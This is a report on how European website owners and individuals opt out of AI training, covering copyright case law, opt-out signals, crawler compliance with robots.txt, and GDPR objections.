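In the leading case on the form a reservation must take, the photographer Kneschke sued LAION over one stock photograph. LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The picture-agency association CEPIC has translated the court's summary of the facts in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

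LAION started with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and dropped the poor matches. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the rest, without the images. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a picture agency's website. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", but did so in an ordinary sentence.

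The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the case in September 2024. It remarked in passing that a disclaimer in natural language may be machine-readable. The legal scholar Quintais called this view "contrary to Recital 18" of the directive.

Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against him in December 2025. It held that the general exception for text and data mining applied, because he had not shown that the agency's sentence was machine-readable in 2021. It also held that LAION was a research organisation and could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, even though commercial developers can use the dataset too.

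Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantive ruling on what makes a reservation machine-readable in an AI context. The law firm Garrigues reads the judgment as linking "machine-readable" to automatic execution, so that software must be able to find, interpret and apply the reservation reliably.

It is hard to say how much of that work the law can require of the developer. A current language model can easily interpret the agency's sentence as a ban on bots, and it would be odd for an AI company to argue otherwise. But a crawler would have to find such sentences in the terms of millions of sites and turn each one into an instruction. The agency's wording, taken literally, would also exclude search engines, which the agency may have wanted to allow. Because the court considered what was machine-readable in 2021, the same sentence might be enough to prohibit a download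 made today.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the case concerned only the creation of the dataset, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description was not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data, while LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining.

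Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the German court will decide on 17 December. That decision may not end the case, because the court has to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Kneschke has to defeat both grounds to win, and the research ground could matter more to other websites. The German research exception has no clause on reservations, so even a machine-readable refusal does not stop a research organisation. This loophole is limited for now because LAION publishes only links, so a company that trains on the images has to download them itself, and a reservation can apply to that copy. The loophole would be larger if research organisations could share the works as well as the links. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons asks the EU to allow this for research datasets so that others can reproduce the results.

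The dispute over natural-language opt-outs affects few websites directly. In Lawenda's data, between 0.41% and 4.51% of opt-outs relied only on a natural-language statement in robots.txt or a similar file. Opt-outs in terms of service, the kind at issue in Kneschke's case, appeared on fewer than one in a thousand sites. They could still cover many works, since one agency's terms can apply to its whole picture collection.

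### Whether training falls under the exception

The opt-out applies only if AI training counts as text and data mining. If it doesn't, developers need another legal basis for copying protected works, which would bring the law closer to the permission system Newton-Rex wants.

The Court of Justice has not yet decided this. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher sued over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini and also claimed that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and because the right the publisher relies on covers only "online use", which he thinks excludes training.

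Szpunar nevertheless addressed the point for completeness. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). These remarks are provisional, since he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he will sometimes give "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions and may refine it in later cases. The opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating and may not discuss training at all.

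His view fits the existing case law. By December 2025, Open Future had found that EU courts consistently treated the use of works for AI training as text and data mining. It is therefore safest for a website owner to assume that developers may use its pages unless it reserves its rights.

A reservation may also help a publisher sell a licence, but only if developers want its text enough to pay. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. A small publisher may be able to refuse but have no power to negotiate.

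### Too many signals and no official list

The European Commission closed its consultation on which opt-out signals AI developers must respect in January 2026. It planned to reach agreement at two workshops, then publish a list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June, and the Commission postponed the second.

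The Disruptive Competition Project objects to all seven candidates discussed so far, and to two in particular. One is the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which lets a site state its reservation in a separate file, in a page's code or in the information a server sends with a page. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, attaches the reservation to an individual work, such as an image. The Project argues that TDMRep adds nothing useful to robots.txt and may contradict it, and that image labels are too easily lost.

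Its members would benefit from having only one signal to follow, but Lawenda's figures support its claim that TDMRep is little used. The protocol was the main signal for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any of the five countries, while robots.txt and Content Signals accounted for more than 93% in each.

Creators whose work appears on other people's sites need an opt-out that stays attached to the work, which robots.txt can't provide. One option is a central register, for which the Commission funded a feasibility study. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the study found that recognition technology could identify works even after people had shared, reformatted or renamed them. Creative Commons also proposes an EU register, and complains that AI companies don't respect the existing tools.

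A robots.txt file that names only some AI crawlers may be too narrow to count as a reservation. In October 2024, the District Court of Amsterdam found such a file insufficient in a case about a news-monitoring service. If other courts agreed, many site owners' opt-outs might not count. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that named only one company's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. Whatever its legal effect, an opt-out of this kind does not exclude other developers' crawlers.

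On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a new signal, a few lines in robots.txt that tell all crawlers not to use a site for AI training. Cooper explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that site owners would no longer have to keep adding new crawlers to a list. The four companies have promised to support the signal by 2027.

The proposal is a submission to the IETF by one person, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, and is not an official standard. The IETF receives over 1,000 such drafts a year. Cooper thinks the companies' support could still make it the usual way to refuse training. She criticises the lack of a matching signal for search, which would have let a site accept search and refuse training in the same simple format.

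### Who refuses in five countries

Lawenda's study is the best evidence on ordinary European websites. Earlier researchers mostly counted popular sites, news publishers or sites already in AI training sets. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national zones from July to September, plus domains from some additional sources for Poland. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.33%) had an opt-out.

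A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt disallowed a known AI crawler across the whole site, or if the site had another signal or statement against AI training. The table shows the results by country. The Hungarian rate is calculated from the country differences in Lawenda's model.

| Country | Sites with an opt-out | Share of opt-outs preset by a platform or host | Share of all registered domains on the list |
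|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 3.82% | 78% | 22.7% |
| Slovakia | 2.94% | 71% | 23.7% |
| Poland | 2.08% | 15–20% | 31.0% |
| Hungary | about 1.0% | 15–20% | 18.3% |
| Germany | 0.70% | 15–20% | 13.4% |

The Polish rate is not directly comparable with the others because the Polish list drew on additional sources. The rate was 1.32% on the part of the list built the same way as the other lists.

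The Czech and Slovak rates are high mainly because of the online-shop platform Shoptet, whose default opt-out produced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, only 0.84% of Czech sites and 0.88% of Slovak sites would have opted out. When Lawenda accounted for each site's platform, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany fell from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33.

The timing also suggests that Shoptet made the decision. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. It is unlikely that so many owners independently made the same choice within a few weeks. One software update may have more than quadrupled the Czech opt-out rate.

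To identify who had set each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms use and with each other. This shows how much the default matters:

| Platform or service | What happens if the owner does nothing | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (shops, Poland) | Refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (shops, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary) | Refuses training, allows search | 60.3–67.0% |
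| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No opt-out | 0.32–2.09% |
| Squarespace | No opt-out | 0.19% |

Shoptet and Squarespace have different customers, so the default does not explain the whole gap. But the gap is too large to explain easily by Shoptet owners caring that much more about AI training. About 1% of Shoptet shops had a line allowing all uses, which suggests that few owners deliberately chose the opposite of the preset. The remaining shops had no such line.

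Even among the files that match no template, Lawenda found that software had probably generated 43%. When trivial differences between files are ignored, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites, depending on the country, had an opt-out file of their own. The owner may therefore have written the refusal personally on at most about one site in 230.

The classification seems reliable. A language model labeled 300 sites without seeing the original results, and its labels matched those results on whether there was an opt-out in all but one case. Lawenda's method could have missed up to about a quarter of opt-outs, but they would still be rare. The method also cannot detect sites that block AI crawlers at the network level without saying so in a file.

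### The sites missing from the lists

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely enter Common Crawl's archive or appear on lists made from that archive. A researcher who uses such a list to count refusals will miss some of the sites that refuse.

Lawenda measured this error in Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose registry publishes all its domain names. In a random sample of 10,000 of the 493,505 registered domains, 7,787 sites responded, and 4.30% of them opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate on the Slovak list from Common Crawl was 2.94%, about a third lower.

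| Slovak sample | On the Common Crawl list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that responded | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Any opt-out | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt-out naming Common Crawl's crawler | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Other opt-outs | 2.59% | 2.03% |

The whole difference comes from sites that name Common Crawl's crawler. Other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups, and the small gap could be due to chance.

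Site owners also play a larger role in the random sample. Platform defaults accounted for 30% of its opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. Excluding those defaults, about 3.0% of Slovak sites in the sample opted out, compared with about 0.9% on the list. Some of these remaining opt-outs came from plugins or copied files, but the lists clearly exaggerate how much platforms decide for site owners.

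Nobody has measured the error in the other countries. If the German list also missed a third of the opt-outs, the true German rate would be about 1.0%, which is still very low.

### Popular sites, news publishers and artists

Popular websites opt out much more often than ordinary ones. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a worldwide popularity list were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as unlisted sites. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall.

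An earlier study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), found a similar gap in AI training data. It examined robots.txt on the sites behind three training sets and found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. These figures are two years old and cover different sites from Lawenda's, so comparing the two can't measure a trend. They show that the largest sources of text refuse most often, so a count of websites understates *r*, the refused share.

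News publishers began blocking AI crawlers early. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute count by Fletcher, cited by Lawenda. In a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these rules, new training sets will lose a larger share of reliable news than of misinformation.

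Large publishers have lawyers and technical staff, and their text may be worth more to developers. Small site owners may want to stay visible in AI search, may not care, or may not know they can refuse. Lawenda's data cannot separate these reasons because they cover only the contents of a site's files.

Many individual creators may not opt out because they don't know how. *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (Liu et al., 2025) surveyed 203 artists and found that over 60% did not know about robots.txt, the file this opt-out depends on. If those artists haven't opted out, that doesn't show that they chose to allow training, though it doesn't show that they would have refused either.

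### Whose decision is a platform's default?

The directive requires rightholders to reserve their rights "expressly". A shop owner who never opened the settings page has arguably not done so. The shop owner may also not be the rightholder, since a photographer or manufacturer often owns the copyright in a shop's product pictures. On a strict reading, many of the preset refusals would have no legal effect.

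The *Kneschke* appeal judgment offers some support for a more generous reading. According to Lawenda, the Higher Regional Court treated the picture agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency was a contractual licensee, so a rightholder need not write the reservation personally. A shop platform also has a contract with its customers, and Shoptet documents its preset and lets owners change it. But the agency had a licence for the photograph itself, while a shop software supplier may have no rights in the pictures its customers upload.

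The cookie-law rule that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent applies less well to a preset reservation against AI training. Consent to tracking gives up a protection, so the law has good reason to require real agreement, whereas a reservation keeps a protection and an owner who disagrees with it can remove it. A mistaken reservation also usually does less harm than mistaken consent, though it still does some. Lawenda notes that one changed default can make thousands of small shops visible or invisible to AI assistants, and that defaults can affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training.

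Courts have not decided the question, and a crawler cannot determine from a single line whether the website's owner chose it. A developer could compare files with known templates, as Lawenda did, to identify preset refusals and then ignore them. Ignoring them would be legally risky without a court ruling and hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice.

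## Whether a website's refusal keeps its content out of AI models

A refusal in robots.txt keeps most large AI companies' training crawlers away from a website. It is much less effective at keeping the site's content out of their models, because developers can find the same text and pictures in old archives, on other sites and in ready-made datasets. Many of the programs that open pages for chatbot users also ignore robots.txt. In the formula, *h* (the share of refusals that recipients honour) looks fairly high for training crawlers, while *s* (the share of data that arrives by another route) may be large but has not yet been measured.

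### Training crawlers

The best direct test of whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt comes from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), by Liu, Luo and colleagues. They built two small websites, one with a robots.txt that barred all crawlers and one with a robots.txt that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed: two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but took the pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, opens pages for chatbot users and raises a separate problem.

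Five of the nine crawlers that visited collect training data, and four of those five obeyed the sites' refusal. That is a good result for a rule nobody enforces, but companies had little to gain by breaking it because the two sites held nothing an AI developer would badly want. Liu and colleagues also recognised crawlers by their declared names and usual network addresses, so they would have missed any crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Another 12 crawlers on their list never visited.

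Nobody can use a site's server logs to check whether Google honors a refusal of AI training. Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to gather pages for both search and AI training. A site owner who wants to stay in search but refuse training adds the name Google-Extended to robots.txt. No crawler has that name, and the entry only tells Google what it may do with the pages Googlebot fetches. Apple has a similar arrangement. Because Googlebot visits the site whatever the owner has chosen, the log looks the same whether or not Google obeys, and the owner has to trust Google.

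Other evidence on whether bots obey robots.txt is less reassuring. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that tested three versions of the file on 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots obeyed some instructions and ignored others, and they complied less as the rules became stricter. AI crawlers were neither the best nor the worst group, and some of the apparent disobedience may have come from impostors using a well-behaved bot's name. The pattern is a problem for training opt-outs, because they usually tell a crawler to stay away from the whole site, which is about as strict as a robots.txt rule can be.

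A company can also obey a site's refusal with its declared crawler while collecting the site's pages with an undeclared one. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web-access protocol, Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search engine company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. The requests came from undeclared programs on changing networks. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. Still, the episode suggests that tests of declared crawlers, like the one by Liu and colleagues, overstate how well the industry as a whole respects refusals.

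### Pages opened for chatbot users

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers user-triggered fetchers, which open a page to answer a chatbot user's question. OpenAI says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user starts the visit. Perplexity takes the same view, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic says all of its bots respect robots.txt.

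OpenAI's practice seems to have changed over time, which may explain why researchers disagree about whether its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeys robots.txt. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their two sites, and the fetcher read robots.txt and stayed away. In March 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues disallowed a single folder and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in it (*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*). The fetcher read the file and opened the page anyway. In December 2025, OpenAI deleted the promise to obey robots.txt from its documentation. In autumn 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues recorded the fetcher's visits to their own test sites and never saw it request robots.txt (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*). Those sites allowed all crawlers, so OpenAI broke no rule there, but a fetcher can't reliably follow a file it doesn't read. Anthropic's fetcher, by contrast, had read the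 file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests.

xAI's fetcher, which serves the chatbot Grok, gives site owners even less to work with. It presents itself as an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser, sends a median of six requests for each question, and uses addresses on more than a thousand networks. An owner who wants to refuse it has no name to write in robots.txt.

Smaller developers follow robots.txt less reliably than the large companies. Liu and colleagues tested 23 fetchers that outside developers run for add-on apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt and another usually didn't. One tried but had a programming error, and only one read the file and obeyed it.

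The most recent European figures come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing. According to PPC Land, TollBit found that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified had reached pages that European sites disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them. TollBit earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough, and it counts every request to a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the fetcher's operator has promised. As PPC Land describes it, the 15% is a share of fetchers, not of visits. Fetchers that few site owners have heard of also have few chances to break a rule, because few sites disallow them. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

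A page that a chatbot opens for a user can end up in a training set, though not automatically. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that trains on its users' conversations may also train on web text that the chatbot brought into them. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also keep pages for a while, and that all three answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another. After a page changed, Anthropic and xAI could keep using the old version for a day or more.

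A refusal after the first visit has little short-term effect on what chatbots can find. Seiden and colleagues planted invented details on 20 websites and gave each visiting crawler a different set, so they could trace any detail a chatbot repeated to the crawler that had collected it. After two months, they told all crawlers to stay away from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots that had found the sites earlier still returned details from both groups. Ten of the 18 had used material from the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, so an owner might have to remove a site from search engines altogether to keep it out of those chatbots.

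This experiment measured live search, not training, and two weeks may be too short for a search index to drop a page. Sites that refused from their first day might have kept more of their content out, but the researchers did not test this. DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, did stop returning details from both groups within a week, so a company can respond quickly.

### Copies and archives

A website's robots.txt file does not cover copies of its content elsewhere. A developer who takes a newspaper's article from a partner site, a forum or Common Crawl's archive has not broken the rule in the newspaper's robots.txt. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, a 2025 legal analysis, calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" for this reason.

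Some website owners block an AI company's own crawler but admit Common Crawl's, whose archive the company can use instead. In 582,281 robots.txt files, Cui and colleagues found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's crawler and its rules for Common Crawl's, including some of this kind.

Other owners refuse AI training in their sites' terms, which crawlers don't read. FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl's archive, contains 197,151 pages from 75 sites whose terms forbid AI training. Cui and colleagues compared the terms of 98 such sites with their robots.txt files. None of the files blocked every training crawler, and 18 allowed all of the AI bots. Many of these pages could therefore have entered FineWeb without anyone ignoring a robots.txt file.

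Cui and colleagues also tested whether trained models could reproduce text from news and magazine sites that refuse AI crawlers. They used only sentences that a Google search found on at most one page, gave each model a sentence and asked for the next one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original in 112 of 1,796 cases (6%), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in 95 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 65.

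The companies may have copied the articles before the sites refused, so the results don't show that any company ignored a refusal. The sentences are from before 10 May 2023, but the researchers collected the robots.txt files in April 2024. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced close matches for 12 older sentences, and hardly any publisher was refusing AI crawlers then. For the commercial models, the prompt also listed words that the missing sentence had to contain, which makes a close match easier to produce without memorisation. The results are reasonable evidence that text from these sites reached the models at some point, but they don't show by which route.

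For a newspaper with decades of articles online, then, a refusal mainly protects what it publishes from that day on.

### Image datasets and the CommonPool audit

Images pose an additional problem because people who assemble image datasets often discard the record of which page each image came from. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied this in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions that had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025.

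CommonPool's makers copied the address of each image and its short description from Common Crawl's archive, but not the address of the page it appeared on. As with LAION's dataset, developers have to download the images themselves. When they do, they don't see a refusal on the photographer's page, because the image is often stored on another company's server. The terms of Amazon's storage service, for example, don't indicate what the photographer wanted. Among the 50 domains that supplied the most images, companies that deliver files for other websites accounted for 27% of the samples, and website hosts for another 19%.

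Lee and colleagues read the terms of those 50 domains, which supplied about 45% of the English samples they studied. About 60% of the samples from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, the automatic copying of content in bulk. A third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use.

This does not mean that 60% of the images had a valid opt-out from AI training. Nearly all the prohibitions were general, and only about 3% of the samples came from sites whose terms also ruled out AI. A site owner may ban scraping to protect the servers or to keep competitors from copying a catalogue. The company that writes the terms often doesn't own the pictures. Lee and colleagues discussed only US law. In the EU, even the picture agency's explicit ban on bots in the *Kneschke* case failed on appeal.

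Copyright notices are even weaker evidence. Lee's team estimates that about 122 million English samples in the full dataset carry one in the caption, the image or the image's metadata. A notice identifies who claims the copyright. But the EU's exception for text and data mining covers copyrighted works, so claiming copyright alone doesn't stop the exception from applying.

The robots.txt files on the image servers are a better guide to what their operators wanted. Lee and colleagues matched these files to about 1.13 million samples from the 50 domains:

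| Crawler | Samples on servers that refuse it completely | Share of samples checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 538,431 | 48% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 313,920 | 28% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 262,029 | 23% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,199 | 20% |
| Any crawler not named separately | 18,595 | 2% |

Almost half of the samples were on servers that refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but a developer can download them without breaking a rule that names only GPTBot. The download software doesn't use an AI crawler's name by default, and very few operators refuse all programs, as the last row shows.

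The figure for CCBot seems odd, since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and CommonPool comes from its archive. Lee and colleagues suspect that operators added the refusal after Common Crawl had visited. Alternatively, Common Crawl may never have visited the server that refuses CCBot, because it only had to read the page that contained the image's address.

Owners have more control over images in a list of addresses than over text in an archive, because the images remain on their original servers. An owner who deletes or blocks an image keeps it from everyone who uses the list later. Lee's team could no longer download about 23% of the images in a subset of 12.8 million. Developers who downloaded those images earlier may still have them.

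### Removing content from a finished model

Once a model has been trained on a page, the only sure way to remove the page's influence is to retrain the model without it. Developers are unlikely to do that for a single website. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Stopping a model from reproducing an article is easier than showing that the article no longer influences it. A company can also filter a chatbot's answers, but this leaves the model unchanged.

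Leaving refused material out of training from the start seems to have little effect on a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues compared models trained with and without the pages that site owners had put off limits in robots.txt files. They call the difference in performance the "data compliance gap" and found no significant gap overall. They concluded that developers can already train capable models while respecting the refusals. Their models were small enough for a university to afford, and they don't know whether the gap would widen with larger models or as more owners refuse.

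This result makes it more likely that the large companies will keep obeying publishers' refusals, but it also weakens publishers' position in licence negotiations. A model trained without a newspaper's articles may still learn the same facts from other sites that reported them.

### Blocking crawlers at the network

A website owner can refuse to send pages to a crawler rather than rely on it to follow the site's instructions. Traffic to many websites passes through a company such as Cloudflare before it reaches the site's server. The company checks each request's declared name, network address and behaviour. If it recognises an unwanted crawler, it can return an error, demand proof that the visitor is human, or send a fake page.

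Liu and colleagues tested how often sites block AI crawlers by requesting the home pages of the world's 10,000 most popular sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14% (1,433 sites) blocked these requests but allowed an ordinary browser. Only 35 of those sites also disallowed the two crawlers by name in robots.txt. Researchers who count opt-outs by reading robots.txt files therefore miss many of the popular sites that block AI crawlers.

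Website owners may believe they have blocked AI crawlers when they have only asked them to stay away. Squarespace promises owners who use its AI setting that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but Liu and colleagues found that the setting only adds lines to robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore.

Cloudflare has made it easier to actually block crawlers. PPC Land reported that from 15 September 2026, the default for domains new to Cloudflare would be to block training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare reasons that an owner who shows advertisements wants people to see the page. The default still allows search crawlers.

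How well a block works still depends on how well the blocker recognises crawlers. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the requests from xAI's fetcher and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, the expected source of bot traffic. Six of the 18 chatbots in the planted-text experiment returned details that programs posing as ordinary browsers had collected. A blocker strict enough to stop all of these would probably turn away some human readers too.

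Googlebot is easy to recognise, but a site that blocks it disappears from Google's search results. Liu and colleagues therefore advise owners to use robots.txt as well, since it is the only place to give Google an instruction narrower than a full block. In the EU there is also a legal reason to use it, because blocking crawlers without stating a reservation of rights may not exclude the text and data mining exception. That could matter when a developer finds the same work on another site.

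### What refusing costs a news publisher

Large publishers may lose readers when they refuse AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which began refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt at various times from mid-2023. They compared each site's traffic with that of sites that had not refused, or had not refused yet. They repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data, and these were the estimated effects within six weeks:

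| Traffic data | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (panel of US households) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The three estimates are close to one another, but only the first interval excludes zero. The Comscore result matters most because it comes from real people's browsing and so can't simply reflect crawlers staying away, but it is the least precise. The estimates stayed negative over a longer period but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Publishers ranked from 101st to 500th showed no loss.

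Zhao and Berman found that traffic to the refusing sites had not been falling relative to the others before the refusals, and that 19 of the 24 publishers made no other change to robots.txt at the time. When they assigned the refusing publishers random refusal dates, none of 50 attempts produced an equally large fall. A short-term loss of traffic at large publishers is therefore plausible, though 30 sites are a small sample for estimating a general figure.

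Their explanation is harder to accept. They suggest that chatbots mentioned the refusing publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Refusing a training crawler in the autumn of 2023 could hardly have changed the models that people were using six weeks later. Refusing user-triggered fetchers could have had a faster effect, but chatbots sent few visitors to news sites then.

The main analysis also stops in May 2024, when Google began putting AI summaries above its search results. Refusing all AI crawlers may hurt a publisher more now that more people get their news through AI. But site owners can now better separate AI training from search. OpenAI lets a site refuse GPTBot, its training crawler, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results if the site allows the search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. A publisher that refuses every OpenAI program gives up that visibility, and ChatGPT-User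 may open its pages anyway.

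## Objecting to the use of personal data for AI training

People in the EU can most easily object to the use of their data for AI training at companies where they have an account, usually through a form or a setting. Objecting is much harder when someone else posted the data or a crawler copied it from a website, because the person may never learn who has it. Regulators have made companies warn their users and simplify their forms, but it is unclear how many people object.

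EU governments now want the GDPR to state that companies can train AI on personal data without consent. The bill that would make this change originally also let people refuse tracking once, in the browser, but the governments have removed that provision from their version.

### Meta's plan and the Board's opinion

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC is the lead EU regulator for Meta and many other technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Meta relied on legitimate interest, so it didn't need users' consent but had to let them object. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025).

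That September, the authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion, so that regulators across Europe would judge AI models by the same criteria. The Board issued Opinion 28/2024 in December. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training but did not approve any particular company's plans. A company has to meet three conditions, which the Board repeated for web scraping in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026):

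- The company must have a legitimate interest, such as developing a chatbot.
- It must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could do the job as well with less of it, it fails.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Most disputes are about the third condition. Under the opinion, regulators should ask whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, and a mention of AI in a privacy policy may not be enough to create that expectation. Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour. The opinion's examples include leaving time between collecting the data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. Under the ordinary right to object, by contrast, people have to give grounds that relate to their own situation.

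An easy opt-out therefore also helps the company, because it strengthens the case for training on the data of everyone who doesn't opt out, though it doesn't guarantee that the case will succeed. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *Digital Regulation* that companies often find it hard to rely on legitimate interest for AI, even though regulators accept AI development as a legitimate purpose.

### The notice, the form and the deadline

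Meta revised its plan after the opinion and scheduled training to start on 27 May 2025. It sent all users a notification in Facebook or Instagram explaining how to object, as it had in 2024. At the Irish authority's request, it also gave users more notice and simplified the objection form. The form had to work inside the apps and in every European country. Meta did not require users to give a reason for objecting.

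Users could also keep their posts out of the training data by making them private, because Meta did not plan to use private posts. Someone who sells pottery on Instagram can hardly do that without losing customers, so the objection form was their only practical option.

The deadline mattered in practice because a late objection can only affect later training, although the right to object doesn't legally expire. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right "largely theoretical" once a person's data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to extract it (the previous section covers attempts to do so). By the deadline, the form had been available for over a year, but Meta had paused the plan for most of that time, so users had little reason to look for it.

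Four days before Meta began training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant an interim injunction against it, which the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had requested. After a summary review, the court found that Meta's interest in training outweighed the users' interests. It accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data and could not reliably anonymise them. It also considered the safeguards, including the early announcement, the objection form and the limit to posts that search engines could already find. The judges acknowledged that the posts might contain sensitive data and data about children or other third parties, but this did not change the result.

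The consumer organisation had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining a user's data from different services without consent. The court found no such combination, because Meta was not linking the data of any particular user across Facebook and Instagram. The ruling came in interim proceedings, so it doesn't settle whether the training was lawful.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the authority "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. The commission ordered Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and in May 2025 it expected that report by October. The annual report, published in June 2026, still listed Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run with European data.

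### Posts by other people

Meta's form warned users that even after they objected, the company might still train on information about them if they appeared in a photo someone else had shared, or if someone else mentioned them in a post or caption. If the reader in Lyon objects but her cousin doesn't, Meta can still use the cousin's public post of a holiday photo with the reader's name in the caption. Her best remedy is to persuade the cousin to delete the post or make it private. People without an account had even less chance to refuse, because Meta notified only its users.

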